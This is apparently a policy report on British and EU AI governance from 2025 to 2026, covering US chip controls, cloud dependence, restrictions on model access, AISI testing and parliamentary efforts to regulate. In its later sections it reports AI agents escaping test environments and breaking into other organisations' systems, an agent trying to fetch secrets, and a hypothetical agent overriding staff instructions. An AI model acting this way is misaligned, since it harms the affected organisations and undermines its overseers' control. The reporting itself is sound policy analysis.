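Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but Washington can still decide which countries may buy them, using the kind of export control that cut off Huawei in 2020.

The Biden administration published its broadest chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. The rule was meant to keep chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and among its closest allies. It sorted the world into three tiers. Companies from the top tier could buy chips almost freely. That tier included Britain and 17 other allies, ten of them EU members, such as Germany, France and the Netherlands. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Austria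 and Portugal, were in the middle tier with most of the world.

A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, not counting small orders and sales to operators that Washington had approved. A company could have built a very large data centre near Berlin without American approval, but might have needed it across the border in Poland. Two European commissioners protested on the day the rule was published that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits.

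On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The caps never took effect, so no European buyer lost chips because of them.

The tiers did not depend on a country's digital laws, so the rule is weak evidence of pressure on regulation. It did show that Washington could treat members of the EU's single market differently, and Washington kept the power behind the rule after withdrawing it. The American government explicitly connected the supply of AI technology to foreign digital rules only in Trump's threat of August 2025, which covered chip exports as well as tariffs.

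### Computing power and cloud services

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), the United States hosted around 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China around 15%, leaving about a tenth for all other countries, including Britain and the whole EU. Pilz and colleagues caution that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. For example, a British company can rent time on a supercomputer in Texas, and an American company may own a supercomputer in Sweden.

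New data centres therefore do not necessarily make a country less dependent. The £31 billion that American companies have pledged to Britain would put more machines there, but many of them would remain American-owned. Adnan Masood, an AI architect at the technology company UST, said in ITPro's *'It’s a strikingly unequal partnership'*, "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard." He expected British customers to find it costly to leave American chips, cloud services and software tools once they had built on them.

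Britain has little prospect of catching up by spending. Stanford University figures cited by ITPro put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware. That is about a fiftieth of what private investors put into American AI in 2024 alone.

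Britain and the EU also depend heavily on American cloud services, which companies and public bodies use to store data and run software on rented machines. Britain's competition regulator found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst firm, estimated that month that European providers had about 15% of the European market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70%.

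American sanctions bind American companies even when their servers are in London or Frankfurt. In 2025, Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. The case alarmed European governments because it suggested how a wider cut-off might begin. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* cites a survey in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Proton, the company behind the survey, benefits from that worry because it sells European alternatives to American email and cloud storage.

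No American official is known to have threatened to cut off cloud services to Britain or the EU. A cutoff would disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments within hours, and would probably end the American companies' European business. Even without a threat, ministers may take the possibility into account when deciding on AI rules.

### The programme to export American AI packages

On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete AI packages abroad. Groups of companies would propose combinations of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government could support sales with loans and guarantees. The order's stated aim was to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on technology from adversaries, above all China.

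The programme sells technology and does not require buyers to drop any regulation, but those who buy the whole package would have more to lose in a later dispute. They would have to replace several things at once to leave, whereas a customer who buys only American chips can still choose a French model to run on them. The British government accepted the same approach when it agreed that September to promote exports of the "full stack".

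Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale* argues that nobody forced Britain to deepen its dependence on American technology. Britain had strong researchers, useful public data and plenty of start-ups, so it negotiated from relative strength. That is a fair criticism of the investment strategy, but none of those strengths would have given Britain a frontier model of its own by 2026. Ministers could have chosen more varied suppliers of computing power, but they had only American companies to turn to for the most capable models.

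### The order of June 2026 and the suspension that followed

The Trump administration's policy on models changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of mostly American companies and agencies so they could repair their systems first. The White House opposed adding about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied the shortage.

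On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme by the start of August, in which:

1. The National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of a model's hacking ability, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
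3. The government works with the developer to choose which partners get it early.

The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not mention foreign users, but it affects them through who gets access first. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 8 October. American officials could get it from 1 September. If AISI counts as a partner, it gets the model up to a month after the Americans and one week before the public. If all the partners are American, AISI gets no access until the public release.

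Organisations abroad also cannot easily find out how the framework affects them, because the tests that decide which models it covers are classified. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the administration had declined to publish the framework itself. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, drawing on CNBC, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

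Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power, an export control directive. Issued on 12 June, it barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials believed that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and said it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply.

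Starmer's government lobbied for an exemption, but Britain's alliance with the United States did not help it. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. It also reported that US officials had meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models, not to target Britain or Europe. That is plausible, given the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

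On 26 June the government let more than 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, it lifted the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation with officials. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained closed to organisations outside the United States, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Also in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request before a launch.

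### Who could test Mythos

Safety testers abroad depend on this access more than ordinary customers do, because they can test a model before release only if the developer supplies it early. AISI cannot require developers to hand over a model. The AI Office has been able to since August 2026, but the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model off that market could argue that the Office has no power to demand it.

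| 2026 | AISI | EU bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Tested Mythos Preview and published results | No known access |
| May | Had its results | Commission still without access after four or five meetings |
| June | Had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release | Anthropic offered access; the directive ended it within days |
| September | Did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | Cybersecurity agency ENISA received Mythos 5, but not 5.1 |
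| October | Testing the latest generation of models | No reported change |

AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had only had conversations with Anthropic.

The difference in April probably owed more to reputation than to Washington. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), Cambridge researcher Harry Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had a proven record. The AI Act does not seem to have been the obstacle, since OpenAI was sharing its cyber model with the AI Office in May. American policy is a much better explanation for June, when the EU lost access that Anthropic had agreed to provide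 days earlier. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces that loss directly to the directive.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, five months after Anthropic's April announcement, but it received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the Commission promised in May to use the powers it would gain in August if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether those powers helped.

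That same month AISI lost its advantage. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, which had not happened before with a major model. Some British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist to suit Trump, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Two weeks later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

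A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, so either American reviewers had already finished with it or the policy was newer than the official claimed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to models the two companies had launched on 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump in New York.

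The White House reversed the request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

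Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. Byrne does not speak for the US government, but an official could make the same connection.

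### Threats made, threats feared and measures carried out

| Action | Status | Known demand on Britain or the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip caps for 17 EU states, January 2025 | Withdrawn before they took effect | None |
| Restrictions on chip exports, August 2025 | Threatened | End digital taxes and rules that Trump considered discriminatory |
| Cut-off of cloud services | Feared | None |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Carried out; lifted after 18 days | None |
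| Request to withhold models from AISI, September 2026 | Carried out; reversed in October | None |

Washington attached a demand about foreign rules only to a threat, and the measures it carried out had other purposes. Those measures are poor evidence that the United States was using access to models to block a British law, but they gave ministers more reason to expect that access could be lost. Before June 2026, a minister considering compulsory testing could treat that risk as speculation. By October, Washington had restricted access twice in four months, though Britain had done nothing to provoke either restriction.

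### What a cut-off would cost the United States

Cutting off allies also hurts American companies. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so the June directive took both models away from Americans too. Dozens of security experts, including staff at Nvidia, Zoom and Mercedes-Benz, signed a letter asking the government to relent, because their colleagues used the models to find weaknesses in Western networks. The American law firm Cravath, which worked with Slaughter and May on its briefing, now suggests that companies relying on a single American AI provider for critical work should make contingency plans. Every suspension gives customers a reason to consider Mistral in France or open Chinese models, which the export programme was meant to keep out of allied markets.

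Cutting off chips or cloud services would hurt American companies, which earn a great deal of money from exporting them. Withholding models from AISI's safety testers would lose them almost nothing, because AISI does not pay for early access in any way that would matter to OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. Safety would suffer, however, because developers would lose the help of testers who have already found flaws in their models. Of these measures, withholding models would therefore lose the United States the least money and do the most damage to the purpose of a frontier AI law.

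ASML gives Europe some leverage. TSMC needs the Dutch company's EUV machines to make Nvidia's best chips, and halting sales or repairs would slow the expansion of chip production that American AI companies depend on. But the Dutch government decides on export licences, not the EU. TSMC already owns many machines, so a ban on new sales would take months or years to affect American developers, while ASML would lose income immediately. ASML also builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, where Washington could retaliate.

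ASML therefore offers some protection against an extreme measure such as a chip embargo, because both sides would suffer badly. The Netherlands would be unlikely to risk the company because a developer was late in giving a model to a testing institute. Britain has no say over Dutch licences. Nvidia uses designs from Arm, Britain's most important chip company, in some of its processors, but Arm has a Japanese majority owner.

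## 2024 to 2026: opposition in Parliament and civil society to Britain's approach

Few of the MPs, peers and campaigners who wanted to regulate AI developers mentioned Britain's dependence on American chips and models. They usually blamed ministers for excessive caution or companies for recklessness, and they disagreed about what a law should do. By the autumn of 2026 they had won considerable publicity and the promise of a government report on copyright, but no rules for frontier AI developers.

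### Lord Holmes's bill and the first complaints

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published just before the election, accepted the Conservatives' reliance on existing regulators but advised the next government to be ready to legislate. Also in 2024, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a committee member told peers in November that innovation and competition should still be the government's "guiding focus". Labour's planned bill was close to what the Lords committee wanted.

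Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, wanted a much broader law. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an independent AI regulator, put general principles into statute and require businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, again without government support. In early 2026 he published a one-page case for legislation, which he described in Computer Weekly. His efforts led to debates in the Lords, but ministers did not adopt any part of the bill.

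Jackson reports that Chi Onwurah had thought Kyle's bill was "coming soon". When she suggested in March 2025 that criticism from Vance and Musk might have delayed it, the department only repeated its promise of a consultation. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, wrote that in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, the government "was seemingly grovelling to Trump and Musk" (Collins (2025), in *We must build public trust in AI and shift the culture*).

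### The Lords and the Commons over copyright

Parliament's hardest fight over AI in 2025 was about copyright. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed amending the government's data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. Peers backed her by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May. The Commons removed her amendment two days later, and peers voted for new versions by 289 to 118 on 19 May and by 242 to 116 on 2 June.

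Ministers used "financial privilege", the rule that the Lords should not insist on changes that cost public money, to justify removing the first of these amendments. Peers gave way in June, since they can delay a government bill but by convention let the elected House have the last word. In return, they were promised only a report and an economic assessment. A year later Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, complained that ministers had still not required the programs that collect material from websites to identify themselves. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, is now attempting part of this in the UK Parliament with the *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), which would require operators of such programs to register.

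The dispute also hurt the campaign for safety rules, because Kyle tied them to copyright in his wider bill.

### The DeepMind letter, ControlAI and the polls

In August 2025 about 60 parliamentarians, including Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledges. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The letter showed the weakness of the voluntary system, because the signatories could only ask Google to explain itself.

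ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, recruited MPs and peers one at a time. More than 100 had joined by December 2025, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, said in July 2026 that the number was over 125. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said in a California Insider article that Britain could prohibit superintelligence and restrict the technologies leading to it while leaving specialised AI alone. One supporter, writing for LabourList, wanted AISI to enforce the prohibition.

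The Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys gave the critics evidence of public support. In one published with the Alan Turing Institute in March 2025, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Citing later figures, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and that 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

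The second figure is more useful because the question included a trade-off. Almost everyone likes the idea of a regulator when they aren't asked what they would give up for it. Support for strict rules fell to 48% when respondents had to consider what other countries were doing, though some of the other 52% may have been undecided. None of these questions measured whether voters cared enough about AI to change their vote.

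### Shutdown powers and a ban on superintelligence

In May 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems in Britain to shut down in an emergency. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell, but the government did not.

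Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the systems. According to Mondaq (2026), this greatly reduced the amendments' chances. The objection is sound for models running abroad, where most of the world's AI computing power is, but the proposal was aimed at machines in Britain. Miotti argued that a country unable to switch those off was not truly sovereign over AI. In October ministers added their own AI powers to the same bill.

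Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. The bill, drafted by ControlAI, defines superintelligence by what it could do, unlike the AI Act, which uses a computation threshold. It would cover any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it could neutralise, evade or subvert the authorities. Nobody can be sure that a model meets this definition until it has been tested or has done harm, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence.

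Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar also proposed a ban on superintelligence, together with a moratorium on AI development until the country had safety regulations.

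Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. It was probably not debated that day, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, used that debate to call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems and for British leadership at the G20. MPs had debated AI safety in December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote.

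### Two committee reports

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which reported in September 2026. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes the committee's main recommendation as a single statutory body to oversee AI, with power to write codes of practice and impose sanctions. Riskier systems would face heavier duties. The committee wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and wanted every company in the supply chain to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. Its members complained that no regulator could test a model before release or block it.

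The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with developers. Its Labour chairman, Liam Byrne, had called AISI to give evidence on 13 October. On 18 November the committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe* (HC 689). The report argued that safeguards would encourage businesses to adopt AI, and calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would be able to pause risky training, require independent checks of safety claims and stop a model's release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards. The EU had already addressed many of them, at least in part.

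| Missing or inadequate in Britain, according to the committee | EU position for the largest models |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Companies set their own limits and defend them to the AI Office |
| Powers to access models | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Code of Practice requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
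| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Some duties during development; doubtful power over models kept off the EU market |
| Compulsory, independently scrutinised assessment before release | Assessment is compulsory; company reports go to the AI Office |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Compulsory for serious incidents |
| Powers to halt unsafe development and deployment | Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market |
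| Safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed | Open models in this tier lose their exemption from documentation duties |
| Liability and routes to redress | Commission gave up its AI liability proposal in 2025 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | AI Office has a channel for them |

Most of the committee's members were MPs from the governing party, so ministers could not easily dismiss its report as an opposition attack. But its timetable gave them plenty of time. Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech before late 2027, more than three years after Labour first promised to legislate.

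### Why ministers could wait

Labour won the 2024 election with a Commons majority of 174. If 38 Labour MPs had rebelled over AI, as many as the Conservatives who rebelled over Huawei, the government would still have won by almost 100 votes. ControlAI's supporters were spread across several parties, and signing a letter did not commit them to vote against their whips.

Ministers also decide how the Commons spends most of its time. Private members' bills share 13 Fridays in a normal session. Bills from MPs who won a place in a ballot go first, and Ten Minute Rule bills like Sobel's come after them. If a bill runs out of debating time, a single objection can usually stop it. Lord Tarassenko told the June 2026 debate that his bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, a change Kyle himself had proposed in 2024, had not been drawn in the Lords ballot. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban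 on ‘superintelligent’ AI* gives lack of time as the reason private members' bills very rarely become law.

The critics also wanted different laws. Some worried most about what AI was already doing, such as rejecting job applicants or making errors in benefit decisions. A 2024 private member's bill in the Lords, described by Bird & Bird, sought to stop public authorities from buying AI whose outputs they could not properly assess. A witness told the human rights committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that Labour's promised bill would be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. Others feared human extinction. A peer warned in January 2026 that Britain might have only five years to act on that risk, according to Parallel Parliament.

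Ministers told critics worried about present harms that existing regulators were already dealing with them, and referred those worried about catastrophe to AISI. Neither answer addressed the case for binding duties on developers, but the critics had not agreed on one bill to propose. In the June debate, Lord Holmes and Lord Thomas wanted common rules for every sector, while Lord Harper, who had served in Sunak's cabinet, opposed a single regulator. Baroness Harding wanted a commission to examine the moral questions first, as a commission had done for embryo research in the 1980s, and called banning the technology "a really bad idea".

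The two committee reports of 2026 brought the groups closer together by both recommending a statutory regulator with powers over developers. By then AI systems had broken out of their test environments and attacked real companies, which provided a present-day example for the arguments about catastrophe. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham took AI seriously only after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI. On that view Parliament had little influence, though MPs' letters and reports may have made it easier for Burnham to act once he wanted to.

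### Whom the critics blamed

In the June 2026 debate, 17 peers spoke before the minister replied. Most wanted new legislation, but none blamed American pressure for its absence. Lord Holmes blamed a false belief that a country must choose between regulation and innovation. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, thought the government feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning. Lord Clement-Jones called the bill a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation". Lord Black blamed technology companies for claiming that any regulation would damage the economy.

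Two peers cited Trump's order on testing frontier models, signed two days earlier, to argue for regulation. Alexander asked whether Britain would make testing compulsory "as the US has now done", although the American scheme was voluntary. Lord Taylor correctly described it as voluntary and asked ministers to go further. Lord Young, a Conservative opponent of heavy regulation, wanted Britain to develop common rules with the United States and build them into trade agreements.

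Most critics who blamed the US government did so in early 2025, soon after Vance's speech in Paris. Onwurah put the idea to ministers as a question, and Collins wrote about the Paris declaration and the renaming of AISI. The parliamentarians who wrote about DeepMind, and Kidron in the copyright dispute, criticised Silicon Valley companies or the ministers who listened to them. The civil society groups that wrote to Burnham in September 2026 did accuse the US government of bullying Britain, but over Britain's digital services tax.

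This is modest evidence against deference as the main cause of the delay. Opposition peers had good reason to embarrass the government by blaming Trump if they believed he had stopped the bill. But most of them had no more access to ministers' private discussions than the public did, and the order Trump had just signed made it awkward to blame him that week. Lord Harper pressed the minister, Baroness Lloyd, on why the government had changed its approach. She replied that AI has many uses and that regulators understand their own sectors, but both were already true when Labour promised the bill.

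## July to December 2026: the Burnham government after the AI agent incidents

Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump administration officials that he would not target American technology companies. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported this on 17 September. No American official is known to have complained about Burnham's plans for AI, so the diplomats were probably anticipating American concerns.

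The episode is weaker evidence about policy. The diplomats still served Starmer's government and could not commit his successor to anything. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week, judged that AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office, so he may have had no rule of his own to give up. Starmer's ministers had been working on compulsory testing, which lapsed in the same weeks. If the assurances covered that work, the lapse would come close to deference. But no published account connects the assurances to the lapse, and Burnham's abolition of the department responsible explains it at least as well.

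Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described British technology policy as having put Washington first by reflex for 20 years. In return, Britain expected access to frontier technology, investment and influence for its AI institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued the same month that Britain's early access to models, which helps national security and growth, was at stake, as was an AI assurance industry that has grown up around AISI and employs more than 12,500 people.

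### The summer's incidents and the meeting in New York

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, repeatedly escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' computers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing reached Hugging Face's production database. Another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website in June, but Australia's prime minister did not disclose this until September. By October, TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, that Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed their own incidents, and that no company had yet been punished. In several cases, the Israeli testing firm Irregular had been evaluating the agents. Some security experts disliked calling the agents "rogue" because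 it shifts blame away from the companies that built them.

The incidents, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the industry's conduct, increased pressure on Burnham to legislate. He raised the subject at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where he also met Trump for the first time, on 22 September. At a breakfast with business leaders he called for a "single set of global principles and standards" on AI. Less than an hour later Trump, in his speech to the Assembly, condemned "globalist" attempts to regulate superintelligence.

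The two leaders then talked for almost an hour, apparently without Burnham mentioning AI. Downing Street repeatedly declined to confirm that he had raised it and left it out of the official account of the meeting, according to Calea Europeană's *Donald Trump l-a lăudat pe premierul britanic în prima întâlnire*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian and Politico. Burnham did ask Trump about the effect of American tariffs on a factory in north-east England. Afterwards he warned the General Assembly about unconstrained AI (Lawless, 2026, *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*).

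Burnham had little to gain by pressing Trump on a question that Trump had answered in public that morning. He stayed silent out of caution and dropped no British rule by doing so. His caution did not protect AISI, however. Three days later, a British official confirmed that Washington had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the effect and insisted that the two governments were working closely together.

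### Narayan's case against a bill, and then for new powers

At Labour's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to calls for legislation by arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

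John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their works in Britain without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. The argument also has little bearing on the companies Labour had promised to regulate, since they mostly train their models abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even if Britain banned all training of frontier models, British hospitals and banks would still use models trained in the United States.

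Narayan sounded different on 12 October, in his first speech since joining the cabinet. He said a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" and that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also argued on democratic grounds that if the state cannot control the technologies a country depends on, the people it represents cannot control them either. That is a better case for binding rules than most that ministers had made since 2024. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that when a journalist asked whether British safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States, Narayan answered that Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it.

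He committed ministers only to exploring ways to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and looking at how organisations report AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also suspected that any duty to report incidents would fall on the victims, such as a hospital, rather than the company that built the AI (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* has her full response).

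American policy was changing in the same week. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and within days the administration dropped its request that developers withhold models from AISI. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* presented this as a softer stance on international work on AI safety. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Washington was therefore already demanding incident reports from the same companies when Britain tabled its measure on AI incidents. A British rule on that subject was much less likely to annoy the White House than compulsory testing, so it is weak evidence of whether ministers would defy an American objection.

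### The October amendment

Since 2018, British law has required the most critical services to protect their computer networks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raises the fines for neglect. The bill was in the House of Lords when the government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October, the date given in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

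The new clause can apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as part of a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article critical of the clause, adds that this could include open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on. On this reading, the size of the model does not matter. A small developer could be covered because a water company uses its software, while a frontier developer with no such customers could fall outside the clause.

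Smith describes the powers as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper reports that the aim is to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, which is closer to Miller's account. Both accounts could be right if an incident triggers the power and officials then investigate it by inspection or testing.

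Much depends on regulations that ministers will make later, after consulting industry. Parliament can normally accept or reject such regulations but cannot amend them. The regulations will probably have to settle questions important to developers, such as how serious an incident must be and what information officials can demand.

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps, and the agent shuts down a treatment plant that staff had told it to leave alone. Officials could investigate, and could probably question the developer as well as the water company. But if the water company's security software had blocked the agent in time, there would be no incident, and reporting the near miss would be voluntary at most.

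Miller thinks this is the clause's main weakness. An agent at his company, HelmGuard, tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. HelmGuard has a commercial interest in the monitoring of AI agents. He argues that many companies would never notice such behaviour because it can be buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. He also objects to the wording, since a company that never supervised its agent cannot lose oversight of it.

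Smith, by contrast, argues that ministers introduced a far-reaching power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament one real chance to examine it. She also warns that rules could slow the arrival of models Britain needs for its own cyber defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Her worry is reasonable, but Britain had no law on frontier AI when those delays happened, so something else must have caused them, perhaps data protection or online safety rules, or the companies' own priorities.

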